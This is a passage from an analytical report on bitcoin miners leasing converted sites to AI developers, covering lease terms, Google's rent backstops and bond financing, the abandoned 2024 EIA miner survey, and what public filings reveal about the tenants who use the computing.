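| Corsicana, unnamed AI lab | 910 | 15 years | $28 billion | $2.1 million |

Including AMD's other 25 megawatts, Riot has leased 1,151 megawatts. Almost none of it is in use yet. In the third quarter of 2026, Riot's data centres brought in $18.4 million, of which only $7.7 million was base rent. Most of the rest was money AMD repaid Riot for fitting out AMD's space. Corsicana's first 400 megawatts are due in September 2027, the next 200 in January 2028 and the last 310 in July 2028.

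The Corsicana contract is a triple-net lease of what 品傳媒 calls powered land. Riot expects construction to cost about $6 million per megawatt, or $5.5 billion in total. J.P. Morgan's figure for a complete data centre is $9 million per megawatt, so the tenant may be doing much of the building or fitting out itself. Riot will contribute $2 million per megawatt and plans to borrow the other $4 million against the project, with the tenant repaying the loan in stages. If Riot can't find a lender, the tenant will pay that share and recover it through lower rent, much as CoreWeave did at Core Scientific's sites.

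Riot's share comes to about $1.8 billion, and so far it has raised money mostly by selling bitcoin. In an early example, it used about 1,080 bitcoin to buy the 200 acres under the Rockdale site for $96 million (AllMind, *RIOT Q4 2025 Earnings Call*). In the first nine months of 2026 it sold 20,264 bitcoin for about $1.5 billion, mainly to develop data centres, according to NewsBTC's *Riot Sells More Than 20,000 Bitcoin as AI Data-Centre Contracts Reach $38B* (2026).

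Riot no longer has enough bitcoin to repeat its third-quarter sale. *Riot Platforms Sold 79% of Its Bitcoin Last Quarter* (Daodu, 2026) reports that the company's holdings fell from 11,380 coins at the end of June to 2,418 at the end of September. At the price on 3 December, the remaining coins would fetch about $136 million. Riot's cash and bitcoin together came to $950 million at the end of September, roughly half of what it has promised to put into Corsicana, so it will probably have to borrow more or issue shares.

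Only the press has named the tenant. In *3个月狂砸600亿美元！Anthropic再签91亿算力大单，与比特币矿企Riot达成长约*, 赵 cites a Bloomberg report, based on people familiar with the deal, that the Rockdale lab is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Riot declined to comment and Anthropic did not respond. If Bloomberg is right about Rockdale and 品傳媒 is right that the same lab took Corsicana, Anthropic will have 1,101 megawatts at the two sites.

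Riot's main tenant seems to be an AI developer that will probably use the computing itself, so Riot may well know the end user's name from its lease. The public has to rely on anonymous sources to identify the tenant. The situation is almost the reverse at Denton, where the public knows who the tenant is but not who its customers are.

### The survey that lasted a month

The Energy Information Administration (EIA) is the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy. On 31 January 2024 it announced a compulsory survey of 82 commercial bitcoin miners, which were to report every month until July. The form asked for each site's location, electricity use and electricity supplier, as well as details of the mining machines and their hashing speed. Companies that refused risked fines.

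The agency argued that it needed the survey because nobody knew how much electricity the miners used. Its estimate ranged from 0.6% to 2.3% of all US consumption. Mines can also appear quickly and in clusters, and utilities can't plan for mines they don't know about. The agency pointed to Plattsburgh, a small city in New York state where miners had pushed up other customers' bills in 2018.

The survey ran into trouble because of how the EIA sought approval for it. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that wants to survey companies normally has to publish its plan, take comments for 60 days and then get approval from the White House budget office. The EIA asked for emergency approval instead, which let it skip the comments. It argued that the price of bitcoin had risen by about 50% in three months, which would encourage more mining, while a severe cold spell was straining the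 grid in much of the country. It said that waiting for the normal process could harm the public. The budget office approved the request on 26 January.

The Texas Blockchain Council, an industry group, and Riot sued in a federal court in Waco, Texas, on 22 February. They argued that there was no emergency, because mining had been growing for years, bitcoin's price often moves by 50%, and the cold spell had ended before the first answers were due. They also argued that the agency's estimate of half an hour per response was far too low, and that the answers would expose commercially sensitive information about their sites and machines. Many in the industry also suspected a political motive, because prominent Democrats in Congress had been pressing for action against miners.

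Judge Alan Albright issued a temporary order blocking the survey the next day. He thought the miners were likely to show that the agency had not met the legal test for an emergency, and that they would suffer irreparable harm, including the cost of complying. On 1 March the agency settled. It agreed to stop the survey, destroy the answers it had received and pay $2,199.45 towards the plaintiffs' legal costs. It also agreed to publish a new proposal and take comments for 60 days before any new survey.

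The miners seem to have had the stronger legal argument, because a cold week in January is a poor reason for a survey lasting until July. But the court never ruled that the government may not ask how much power a mine uses, and the settlement left the EIA free to ask through the ordinary process. The objection about sensitive information is weak in Riot's case, because the company already publishes its hashing speed and site capacity for investors. That objection probably matters more to private miners, which publish almost nothing.

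By 2026 the EIA had turned to data centres more generally, and it started more cautiously. That spring it announced voluntary pilot surveys of operators in Texas, Washington state and northern Virginia, covering energy sources, electricity use, buildings, servers and cooling. It also told two senators that it was planning a compulsory national survey. A pilot gives the agency time to find out which questions operators can answer, and makes it harder for anyone to claim later that the compulsory survey came without warning.

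### What an electricity figure can show

With the 2024 survey, the government could have learned nearly everything about what a mine was doing. It could have used the mine's electricity use and the efficiency of its rigs to calculate how many guesses the mine made and roughly how much bitcoin it earned.

An AI site's electricity use is a much less precise guide to what its computers are doing. Under the assumptions used for Saltbush's hall, 910 megawatts at Corsicana could power 650,000 H100s, and a 90-day training run on all of them would perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The same electricity could instead run a chatbot for millions of people.

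The size of a site's grid connection gives only an uncertain ceiling on its computing power. Riot described Corsicana's approved connection as one gigawatt, then in early 2026 planned 756 megawatts of IT power there, and by November had leased 910. If the connection hasn't changed, the grid power needed for each megawatt of IT power fell from 1.32 megawatts to 1.10, perhaps because of a more efficient design or a different way of counting. An outsider who knew only the size of the connection could easily have misjudged the IT power by a fifth.

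Monthly readings would still be useful because they could show when a hall started up and when a mine closed for conversion, as when Hut 8 clears about 200 megawatts of rigs from a site. Satellite images and building permits can also reveal some of this, but meter readings are harder to misinterpret.

None of these readings includes a name. To identify AI developers, the EIA or the Texas commission would have to ask each large site who its tenants are as well as how many megawatts it uses. At Corsicana the answer would probably identify the developer nearly a year before the first hall has power, but at Denton it would identify only CoreWeave.

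## TeraWulf, Fluidstack and Google: who guarantees the rent

Lenders who finance a mine's conversion also want to know who will rent it, because the rent repays them. In the second quarter of 2025, TeraWulf had revenue of $47.6 million, all from bitcoin (TeraWulf, 2026). That October, one of its subsidiaries borrowed $3.2 billion to build AI data centres at Lake Mariner, TeraWulf's site in western New York. The subsidiary could borrow so much because Fluidstack, a young British company, had already leased the buildings, and Google had promised to step in if Fluidstack stopped paying.

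### Three leases and a promise from Google

Fluidstack is a neocloud that builds and runs clusters of AI chips for AI labs and other large companies. On 13 August 2025 it leased two buildings at Lake Mariner, which TeraWulf calls CB-3 and CB-4. TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US securities regulator, values these leases at about $3.7 billion over ten years. Within days Fluidstack also leased a third building, CB-5. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements* (2025), a notice from Fluidstack's lawyers, values the three leases at $6.7 billion, or about $16 billion if Fluidstack uses all its options to extend. According to TeraWulf's later figures, CB-3 has about 42 megawatts of IT power and the other two buildings have 168 each, for a total of 378 megawatts.

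Google agreed to backstop $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's obligations for CB-3 and CB-4, and another $1.4 billion for CB-5. In return, TeraWulf gave Google warrants, which are rights to buy new shares at a fixed price, in this case one cent each. Google received warrants for 41 million shares with the August 13 leases. TeraWulf (2025) announced warrants for another 32.5 million with CB-5, which raised Google's potential stake to about 14%.

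TeraWulf's shares closed at $11.70 on 4 November 2026, according to 智东西's *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026). At that price Google's 73.5 million shares would be worth about $860 million, a large fee for guaranteeing $3.2 billion. TeraWulf's other shareholders bear the cost, because they will own a smaller part of the company. The warrants also distort TeraWulf's profits, because it has to revalue them every quarter. The revaluation added $756 million to its loss in the second quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *TeraWulf Revenue Climbs 50.7% as HPC Leasing Reaches 83% of Sales* (2026) reports that it produced a gain of about $728 million in the third quarter.

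Google's guarantee for each building takes effect only when TeraWulf has finished the building and the lease has begun. Until then, Google pledges its warrants to the lenders financing construction. The lease for the CB-3 building began in July 2026, and $600 million of Google's guarantee took effect with it.

### Rent, debt and building costs

TeraWulf's subsidiary WULF Compute sold the $3.2 billion of bonds at 7.75% interest. Investors placed orders for more than $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). The rating agencies Moody's and Fitch still rated the bonds Ba2 and BB, near the top of the junk range. WULF Compute must repay them in 2030 according to 智东西, but in 2027 according to the law firm Cahill (2025).

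Fluidstack's leases should bring in about $670 million a year, of which TeraWulf expects to keep $565 million after running costs, according to Quartr's *TeraWulf (WULF) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Griffin (2026), in *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*, reports a building cost of $8.9 million per megawatt. For Fluidstack's three buildings, that gives roughly the following:

| Item | $ million |
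|---|---|
| Construction of 378 MW | 3,364 |
| Bonds | 3,200 |
| Rent per year | 670 |
| Running costs per year | 105 |
| Interest per year | 248 |
| Left over per year | 317 |

The debt and the cost match slightly less closely than they appear to, because WULF Compute's projects also include about 60 megawatts that Fluidstack doesn't rent. But the table shows why investors were keen. Once all three buildings are open, the rent left after running costs will be more than twice the interest.

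Repaying the bonds is harder. Even if TeraWulf spent the whole surplus on repayment, it would still owe more than half of the $3.2 billion in 2030. It will probably have to borrow again to repay the rest, with at least five years left on the leases. The new lenders will then make their own assessment of Fluidstack.

### What Google would owe

TeraWulf has published the form of its agreement with Fluidstack and Google for CB-3 and CB-4. If Fluidstack fails to pay its rent or becomes insolvent, TeraWulf must notify Google, which has 30 days to check the facts and decide what to do. Google can either pay the overdue rent and take over the lease, or pay a termination fee and let TeraWulf end the lease.

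Google may choose the fee only if Fluidstack defaults after the first six years, or if the equipment in the building could draw less than half of an agreed amount of power. Otherwise, it has to take over the lease. If Fluidstack has missed payments but isn't insolvent, Google can also pay the rent for a while and put off the decision.

If Fluidstack became insolvent in 2029, with all three buildings full of chips, Google would have to become the tenant and pay about $670 million a year, assuming CB-5 has the same terms. Over the seven or so years left, that would total about $4.7 billion, well above the $3.2 billion in the announcements. However, Google would also gain a right to end the lease early, which may limit its exposure to $3.2 billion. TeraWulf omitted the details of this right and the schedule of termination fees from its public filing.

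If Fluidstack instead failed in 2034, Google could pay the fee and leave. It would then receive a share of the TeraWulf subsidiary that holds the buildings. The share would equal the fee divided by the total cost of developing the buildings, so a fee of $1 billion would buy a little under 30%.

The rule about half-empty buildings gives TeraWulf and Google a financial reason to count the hardware. After a default, a good deal of money might depend on how much power the installed equipment could draw, so they would have to establish that figure. They could do so without finding out who had been using the chips.

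### Barber Lake and River Bend

Cipher Mining, now called Cipher Digital, made a similar deal a month after TeraWulf. Fluidstack leased 168 megawatts at Cipher's Barber Lake site in Texas for ten years, for about $3 billion, according to Davis Polk's *Cipher Mining 168 MW, 10-year AI hosting agreement with Fluidstack*. Fortune (2025) reported that Google backstopped $1.4 billion of the rent and received a 5.4% stake in Cipher. Cipher then sold $1.4 billion of bonds at 7.125%.

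In November 2025 Fluidstack took another 39 megawatts from Cipher for about $830 million. Google added $333 million to its backstop, according to Davis Polk's *Cipher Mining additional 56 MW, 10-year AI hosting agreement with Fluidstack*. The Energy Mag's *Cipher to Raise $333 Million More for Barber Lake Build-Out* (2025) reports that Cipher planned to sell the same amount of further bonds, so the bonds and the backstop both came to $1.733 billion. TeraWulf also borrowed exactly what Google had guaranteed at Lake Mariner, so the companies seem to have based the size of Google's guarantee on how much they wanted to borrow.

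Hut 8, another miner, is building a 245-megawatt data centre for Fluidstack at River Bend in Louisiana, and Google backs the rent there too. The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Raises $3.25 Billion Debt at 6.192%* (2026) describes a 15-year lease worth $7 billion and bonds that run until 2042. S&P and Fitch rated the bonds BBB−, the lowest investment grade.

| Site | IT power (MW) | Initial term | Initial value | Rent per MW per year | Bonds | Interest rate |
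|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | 378 | 10 years | $6.7 billion | $1.8 million | $3.2 billion | 7.75% |
| Barber Lake (original terms) | 207 | 10 years | $3.8 billion | $1.9 million | $1.73 billion | 7.125% |
| River Bend | 245 | 15 years | $7 billion | $1.9 million | $3.25 billion | 6.192% |

Hut 8 and Cipher charge Fluidstack nearly the same rent per megawatt, but Hut 8 borrowed about $13 million per megawatt to Cipher's $8.4 million, and pays less interest. Since the tenant is the same, the difference probably has more to do with the terms of the lease and the guarantee. Wallstreetcn's *Major Divergence in AI Data Center Bond Credit Quality* (2026) reports Fitch's view that Google-backed projects can rank anywhere from investment grade to nearly junk, depending on how firmly the contracts bind the parties. By the same reasoning, Fitch gave its highest rating to bonds that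 rely on Oracle, because Oracle had promised to pay the rent unconditionally, even though its finances are weaker than those of the other technology giants.

### Leasing to Anthropic without Fluidstack

In July 2026 TeraWulf leased about 401 megawatts at its Justified campus in Hawesville, Kentucky, directly to Anthropic, an AI developer that is reportedly also Riot's main tenant. The 20-year lease is worth about $19 billion, or $2.4 million per megawatt a year, and up to about $33 billion if Anthropic extends it twice. TeraWulf expects to spend $10 million to $12 million per megawatt, also more than at Lake Mariner.

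Anthropic signed the lease itself, so the tenant is an AI developer that will presumably use much of the computing, and its name was public more than a year before the first hall was due. The Kentucky Public Service Commission's *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments*, from a state file on the site's electricity supply, also name Anthropic as the tenant and describe the former aluminium smelter that the data centre will replace. Texas regulators don't normally publish such information about large power users.

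Even without Fluidstack, the Anthropic lease needed a guarantor. When the lease was new, Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test* reported that TeraWulf expected investment-grade support for Anthropic's payments. On 4 November 2026, TeraWulf announced that Google would provide it. Moadel (2026) reports in *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* that the support for each of the three buildings starts only when its last hall is ready, so TeraWulf and its lenders carry the risk during construction.

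If Anthropic defaults after that, Google must either take over the lease or pay down the project's debt. Griffin reports that Google can recover the cost of this support from Anthropic, and that the support ends if Anthropic achieves specified investment-grade ratings. Google's own models compete with Anthropic's, so a default could leave Google with the use of a rival's data centre.

Bitdeer, another miner, has a lease in Norway backed by letters of credit instead of a technology company's guarantee. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a stated amount when the landlord presents the agreed documents. The landlord can usually collect without first winning a lawsuit against the tenant, but only up to that amount and only while the letter is valid. The bank will want to know whether the tenant can reimburse it, and may demand cash as security, but it has little reason to ask what the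 tenant's chips are computing.

### What lenders learn about the occupant

According to TeraWulf's filing, Somerset Operating Company owns the 621-acre Lake Mariner property and leases about 43.5 acres of it to a TeraWulf subsidiary. That subsidiary sublets to another, Akela Data, which sublets the data centre to Fluidstack. Three leases therefore separate the landowner from Fluidstack, which in turn has its own customers.

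The agreement with Google also protects any "Fluidstack Strategic Customer", meaning a customer whose contract with Fluidstack requires at least 200 megawatts. CB-3 and CB-4 together have only slightly more than that, so the companies probably had a particular customer in mind, though they didn't name it.

The public filing doesn't show who owns the chips either. The agreement covers equipment that Google may own inside the buildings. Akela also signed agreements with unnamed "providers" of property for use there, and in some circumstances these providers could take over Fluidstack's leases. The providers could be companies that finance or supply the chips.

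TeraWulf, Fluidstack and Google may show the agreement to current or prospective lenders who need to see it and must keep it confidential, so those lenders can learn the terms of the guarantee. The published agreement doesn't require Fluidstack to tell lenders who its customers are or what they use the chips for. The Fluidstack lease might, but TeraWulf left it out of the public filing. A careful lender would probably ask for the name of a customer that takes most of a building, since Fluidstack's ability to pay depends on that customer, but the filings don't show that any lender did.

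In its *CASE STUDY* on WULF Compute, the rating agency Moody's describes assessing how dependable the rent is and how well the contracts protect it. It also considered construction, the dependence on a few tenants, Google's support and the arrangements for holding cash for bondholders. These factors all bear on whether investors will be repaid, which doesn't depend on whether a tenant's customer is training a model or running a chatbot.

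Google probably knows more about the occupants than the lenders do. In its results for early 2026, TeraWulf (2026) said it was working with both Fluidstack and Google to coordinate the delivery of the buildings with the installation of technology. If Google took over a lease, it would also have to negotiate directly with any strategic customer still there.

TeraWulf and Fluidstack formed a joint venture in October 2025 to build a 168-megawatt data centre in Abernathy, Texas. Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Joint Venture With TeraWulf* (2025) describes the end user only as a global hyperscale AI platform. Two months later the joint venture sold $1.3 billion of bonds at 7.25%, according to Cahill (2025). The companies evidently knew who the end user was, but were able to borrow the money without naming it publicly.

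### Could regulators use lenders' checks?

Lenders have an advantage over most regulators because a miner can't easily refuse to answer them. A company that needs $3 billion will hand over contracts, building schedules and technical reports that it would fight to keep from a government survey. A regulator could use the lenders' work without repeating it by asking every company that sells data centre bonds to file a confidential list of the tenant, the guarantor, the chip owners and any customer that takes most of a building.

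The confidentiality clauses in the Lake Mariner agreement let the companies disclose information when a law or subpoena requires it. TeraWulf must also give the securities regulator any schedule it left out of its filing, if the regulator asks. But the regulator's job is to protect investors, and it would need a reason related to that job to ask about AI models.

Timing is a bigger problem, because lenders do most of their checking before they lend and the Lake Mariner leases last ten years. Fluidstack could replace its customers several times in that time, and bondholders might not care as long as the rent was paid. The bonds also change hands, so many of the investors who hold them in 2029 will have had no part in the original checks.

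A strong guarantee from Google can also give investors less reason to examine Fluidstack's finances, and even less reason to examine those of its customers. Wallstreetcn reports that, in Fitch's view, investors had been relying on names like Google's while overlooking construction delays and the guarantor's rights to withdraw. Investors who overlook risks to their own money are unlikely to look closely at who is training which models.

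Some projects have few outside lenders. Riot paid for much of its early AI work by selling bitcoin, and a hyperscaler can build a data centre with its own cash. Banking law also requires a bank to verify its own customer, which here would be the miner's subsidiary rather than somebody renting chips from Fluidstack. Lenders' files would therefore be most useful as a record of who had signed which contract when construction began. A regulator trying to find out who was training a model at Lake Mariner in 2029 would do better to ask Fluidstack.

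### Late buildings and one guarantor for many leases

The delays at Lake Mariner have been modest so far. TeraWulf first expected CB-3 in the first half of 2026, and rent on it began on 13 July. It planned to open CB-5 in the second half of 2026 and now expects to have all of it running by the end of March 2027. By early November, Fluidstack's equipment had live power in two of CB-4's four halls, but rent on them had not started. Costs have stayed within the original range of $8 million to $10 million per megawatt.

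Even a short delay matters when interest on the bonds is already due. A delay also postpones Google's support, so the protection is weakest while the building is unfinished. Fitch rated Cipher's first bonds BB−, a step below TeraWulf's, because of "elevated completion risk", according to Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining’s $1.4 billion secured notes at ‘BB-‘* (2025). Cipher expected its tenants in the summer of 2026. NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026) reports that Cipher recorded its first lease revenue in the third quarter and has extended the Barber Lake lease to 20 years, so Fitch seems to have been somewhat too pessimistic.

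The miners have little equity to absorb serious losses. At the end of June 2026 TeraWulf owed about $5.2 billion in bonds and other debt. It had $3 billion of cash, but its assets exceeded its liabilities by only $148 million, partly because of the warrants. Cipher reported a profit of $31.6 million for the third quarter, but *Cipher Q3 Profit Rests on $127M Google Warrant Gain* (Reiner, 2026) shows that this depended on a $127.2 million gain from revaluing Google's warrants. Without it, Cipher would have lost about $96 million.

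Fluidstack has made much larger commitments than either miner. Under the original terms, it will owe about $1.5 billion a year for Lake Mariner, Barber Lake and River Bend once all three are open. It can afford this only if its own customers keep paying. If one customer accounts for most of the computing, losing that customer could cause Fluidstack to default at several sites at once.

Google would then face claims from several landlords at once. Its stated backstops for Lake Mariner, Barber Lake and Abernathy total $6.2 billion, not counting River Bend or the Anthropic lease. Google can afford that, and it might welcome the extra data centres if demand for AI were strong. But Fluidstack and Anthropic would be most likely to fail in a slump in that demand, when Google would have the least use for their buildings and a strong reason to use every exit its contracts allow.

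### What would happen to the chips and their users

If Fluidstack failed and Google took over Lake Mariner, a strategic customer with equipment still in the buildings could stay for up to a year or until the initial term ended, whichever came first. It would have to sign a new contract with Google and pay a commercially reasonable rent, unless somebody else was already paying Google rent for the same space. Google would let the customer's staff in to remove machines and could have its own people watch. Customers who need less than 200 megawatts get no such promise in the published agreement. They would have to rely on their contracts with Fluidstack, which might be worth little in an insolvency.

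If Google paid the termination fee instead, TeraWulf would have a building without a tenant. Google would have up to 120 days to remove any equipment it owned. Anyone else with chips in the building might sell them, move them to another data centre or make a deal with the next tenant. A developer in the middle of a training run could save its model and, if it found enough chips, continue elsewhere.

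TeraWulf would see the racks being removed but might never learn where the old customer had moved its work. An outsider tracking the site might notice only a few months of lower electricity use, then a new customer in TeraWulf's accounts.

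## Hut 8: leases whose tenants are not named

Outsiders know that Fluidstack is the tenant at Lake Mariner. They also soon learned that it had leased Hut 8's River Bend site in Louisiana, because Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces $7 Billion Data Center Lease With Hut 8* (2025) identified it in December 2025. In 2026 Hut 8 leased out Beacon Point, a much larger campus in Texas, without naming the tenant. Over the next four months, newspapers identified the tenant, a cloud company and an AI developer that would use about half the campus. They relied on anonymous sources throughout, and no end user has emerged for the other half.

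### How the names came out

Beacon Point covers 525 acres in Nueces County, near Corpus Christi. Hut 8 picked the site because it could get power there quickly. It first meant the site for American Bitcoin, an affiliate that keeps its mining rigs at Hut 8's sites, but Beacon Point has never been a bitcoin mine. AEP Texas, the local electricity company, has agreed to deliver 1,000 megawatts.

On 6 May 2026 Hut 8 (2026) announced a 15-year, $9.8 billion triple-net lease for 352 megawatts of IT power at Beacon Point. It described the tenant only as "high-investment-grade", meaning that rating agencies consider it very unlikely to default. According to Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026), Hut 8 declined to name the tenant. Its law firm, King & Spalding, called the tenant "confidential" but said the tenant would use the site for both training and inference.

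On 20 July the same tenant leased another 352 megawatts on nearly the same terms. That filled the campus, with 704 megawatts of IT power leased for $19.6 billion, or up to $50.2 billion if the tenant uses all its options to extend. In its announcement, Hut 8 (2026) also said it was building to DSX, Nvidia's standard design for very large AI data centres, and had redrawn the first hall to fit it. The change gave 57% more IT power from the same land and grid connection. The design is only a weak clue to the tenant's identity, because any large buyer of Nvidia's chips might want a building designed for them.

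The *Financial Times* reported on 28 July that the tenant was Nvidia itself, citing five people familiar with the deal. Rajan and Mukherjee (2026) wrote in the Reuters article *Nvidia behind $50 billion lease on Texas data center, FT reports* that they could not immediately verify this. Hut 8 did not respond to them, and an Nvidia spokesperson talked about DSX without confirming or denying the report. The *Financial Times* also said that Nvidia might sublet the site to neoclouds that buy its chips.

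On 31 August, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Nvidia would hold the lease, and that Lambda, a neocloud in which Nvidia has invested, would fill the building with Nvidia chips and sell the computing to Anthropic for $35 billion. Reuters and AFP each had a source confirm the deal between Lambda and Anthropic. The Reuters source put the capacity at about 350 megawatts, according to BIC Magazine's *Anthropic signs 35b AI cloud deal tied to Texas data center*. AFP's source said the contract would last six years (Kitson, 2026, *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia*). The three news organisations may have spoken to some of the same people, so their reports may not be fully independent. On 2 September, w.media's *Anthropic strikes US$ 35 billion cloud deal with Lambda* (2026) reported that none of the companies had commented publicly.

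By early September the chain looked like this:

| Layer | Company | Public evidence | Confirmed by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Hut 8 | Its own announcements | Yes |
| Tenant (15 years) | Nvidia | *Financial Times*, *Wall Street Journal* | No, but Nvidia did not deny it |
| Chip owner | Probably Lambda | Differing accounts of the *Journal*'s report | No |
| Cloud operator | Lambda | *Wall Street Journal*, Reuters, AFP | No |
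| End user of about 350 MW (6 years) | Anthropic | *Wall Street Journal*, Reuters, AFP | No |
| End user of the other 350 MW or so | Unknown | – | – |

The accounts disagree about who the tenant is and who will own the chips. The Next Web's *Anthropic has signed a $35bn cloud deal with Nvidia-backed Lambda* (2026) says that Lambda holds the lease and that Nvidia has a separate arrangement with Hut 8. Most other accounts identify Nvidia as the tenant, which is more plausible because Hut 8 described its tenant as investment-grade and Lambda is a start-up. Ownership of the chips is less clear. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic's $35B Lambda Deal* says that Lambda will install chips it buys from Nvidia. Entrepreneur India's *Anthropic Signs USD 35 Bn Computing Deal with Nvidia* (2026) calls them "Nvidia-purchased chips", which could mean that Nvidia keeps them.

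The reports also leave unclear what Anthropic will do at Beacon Point. The Reuters source said the capacity would help meet growing demand for Claude, which sounds like inference, but King & Spalding mentioned training as well.

### Six years of computing and fifteen years of rent

Anthropic's contract is worth about $16.7 million per megawatt a year, while the rent on the building averages about $1.9 million. Most of the difference presumably covers chips, electricity and Lambda's profit. Lambda will also pay Nvidia an undisclosed amount to use the building. The Energy Mag warns against adding the $35 billion to the $19.6 billion, because some of Anthropic's money will eventually reach Hut 8 as rent.

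The two contracts also end years apart. With rent rising 3% a year, one 352-megawatt phase would bring Hut 8 about $3.4 billion in the first six years and $6.4 billion in the next nine. If Nvidia is the tenant, it will owe that $6.4 billion whether or not Anthropic stays. The companies have not disclosed how they would share the loss if nobody wanted the space. The name in the second-to-last row of the table could change around 2033 without any change in Hut 8's accounts.

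Hut 8 may also see less of what happens inside its buildings than Core Scientific does at Denton. Core Scientific runs its buildings and bills CoreWeave for power. Hut 8 expects to keep nearly all the rent from Beacon Point as operating income because the tenant pays the running costs. The leases are not public, but a tenant that pays those costs often manages the building too, so Nvidia or Lambda, rather than Hut 8, might read the meters and receive the deliveries.

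By 20 July Hut 8 had raised investment-grade debt for the first phase, half of the campus, although the tenant had not been publicly named. The Energy Mag gives the amount as $4.25 billion, at 6.129% interest and due in 2042. That is about $12 million per megawatt of IT power. The loan is secured on the project, so lenders cannot pursue Hut 8's other assets. They would probably not have agreed to this without knowing who would pay the rent, so the large investors and the rating agencies had presumably learned the name in confidence.

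### The December lease and American Bitcoin's rigs

On 1 December 2026 Hut 8 announced another lease, worth $7.2 billion over 18 years, with "a developer of frontier AI models". EconoTimes' *Hut 8 Launches 200 MW AI Data Center Build-Out* (2026) reports that Hut 8 did not identify the tenant, the location, the utility or the equipment supplier. The lease uses about 200 megawatts of grid capacity that is already live. A Hut 8 affiliate will build the data centre and aims to finish in the second quarter of 2027. Two ten-year extensions could bring the lease's total value to about $21.3 billion.

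The tenant is paying a high rent, averaging $2 million a year for each megawatt of grid capacity, compared with $1.3 million at Beacon Point. Some of the gap comes from the longer term, which raises the average because the rent again rises by 3% a year. The rest is probably a premium for getting live power within months, and perhaps also for a weaker credit rating. Hut 8 described the Beacon Point tenant by its credit rating, but in December it described this tenant by its line of business.

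On the same day, Hut 8 disclosed changes to its contracts with American Bitcoin. *Hut 8 signs 18-year $7.2B lease with frontier AI developer* (2026), secwatch.observer's automated summary of the filing, lists $25 million upfront, another $25 million for removing rigs, and monthly payments totalling up to about $410.7 million over 36 months. Hut 8 also gave notice that about 200 megawatts of rigs must be removed. The summary does not specify who pays whom, but Hut 8 is presumably compensating American Bitcoin for giving up its space.

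If so, the terms look generous. Using 200 megawatts continuously for three years would consume about 5.3 million megawatt-hours, so the maximum monthly payments come to roughly $78 per megawatt-hour. At July's mining income, an average rig would have earned about $45 per megawatt-hour and an efficient new one about $85, before paying for electricity. American Bitcoin could therefore receive nearly as much for removing its rigs as it would have earned before electricity costs by running efficient new ones, and it could still run its rigs elsewhere. But the maximum may cover more capacity than the 200 megawatts in the notice, and the two companies are affiliated, so they may not have negotiated as unrelated companies would.

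The rigs are very likely leaving the site where the new tenant is going. The rigs cannot be at Beacon Point, which is due to get its first power in early 2027, and the new data centre cannot be there because the other tenant has taken the whole campus. The December lease raised Hut 8's total grid capacity under AI leases from 1,330 to 1,530 megawatts, so the new data centre is also outside the capacity already counted at River Bend. That leaves an existing Hut 8 site with about 200 live megawatts, and Hut 8 is clearing about 200 megawatts of rigs. The match in size and date is hard to explain otherwise, but Hut 8 reported the two agreements separately and has not publicly linked them to the same site.

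The announcement also shows how hard it is to follow these contracts through company totals. Hut 8 valued its AI leases at $35.4 billion, but EconoTimes points out that the $26.6 billion the company had reported in November plus the new $7.2 billion makes only $33.8 billion. The total including every optional extension, $89.1 billion, does roughly match the earlier deals plus the new one. One possibility that fits both totals is that an existing tenant turned about $1.6 billion of an optional extension into a firm commitment. If so, this happened with little public explanation.

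### What the descriptions give away

CleanSpark, another listed miner, has leased 175 megawatts in Georgia to a company it identifies only as investment-grade. That probably rules out most neoclouds as the direct tenant, since companies like Fluidstack need someone else's guarantee. The tenant could still be a hyperscaler, a chip designer or one of many companies outside technology. But CleanSpark's lenders can judge from the description whether the tenant can pay, which is what they care about most.

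Applied Digital, a data centre developer in Dallas, was slightly more specific in November 2026. *Applied Digital Signs $5.4 Billion, 18-Year Hyperscaler Lease for 150 MW* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company called its new tenant a "tier-one investment-grade hyperscaler". Taken literally, that leaves about five candidates, but "hyperscaler" is used loosely. The Next Web's *Nvidia is the mystery tenant behind Hut 8's $50bn Texas data centre* describes the Beacon Point tenant as an "unnamed, investment-grade hyperscaler", and readers who took the word literally would have looked at companies other than Nvidia.

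"A developer of frontier AI models" is the most useful of these phrases for finding out who trains large models, because only a handful of companies fit it and the tenant will probably use most of the computing itself. Anthropic is an obvious guess, given its reported or confirmed deals with several miners, but so is OpenAI, and neither guess is reliable. CleanSpark's description, by contrast, could cover a tenant two contracts away from the end user, as Nvidia seems to be at Beacon Point.

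### What US law requires

Until November 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required a listed company to name any customer that brought in 10% or more of its revenue if losing that customer would seriously harm the business. The SEC then replaced this rule with a more general duty to describe the company's dependence on certain customers where that is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Accounting standards still require a company to report when a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, and how much, but they don't require it to name the customer. A landlord might therefore write only "Customer A", although Core Scientific does name CoreWeave.

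A company that signs a material agreement outside the ordinary course of its business must file a Form 8-K within four business days, giving the date, the parties and the main terms. It can usually treat routine contracts as exempt, unless its business depends substantially on them. It may still announce an exempt contract under the form's "other events" heading, which does not specifically require it to name the other party.

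Hut 8's filing of 1 December used both headings. It probably reported the changes to American Bitcoin's contracts, which name both sides, under the compulsory heading and the AI lease under the voluntary one. A company that builds data centres to lease can reasonably argue that leasing is its ordinary business. The argument is weaker for Beacon Point because Hut 8 depends heavily on that contract. In July, its tenant accounted for almost three-quarters of the value of Hut 8's AI leases.

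Even when a company has to file the contract itself, it can black out parts that are not material and that it normally keeps private. Some companies have removed the other party's name this way. But a company may not mislead investors, so Hut 8 could not lawfully have called its tenant investment-grade unless the tenant was.

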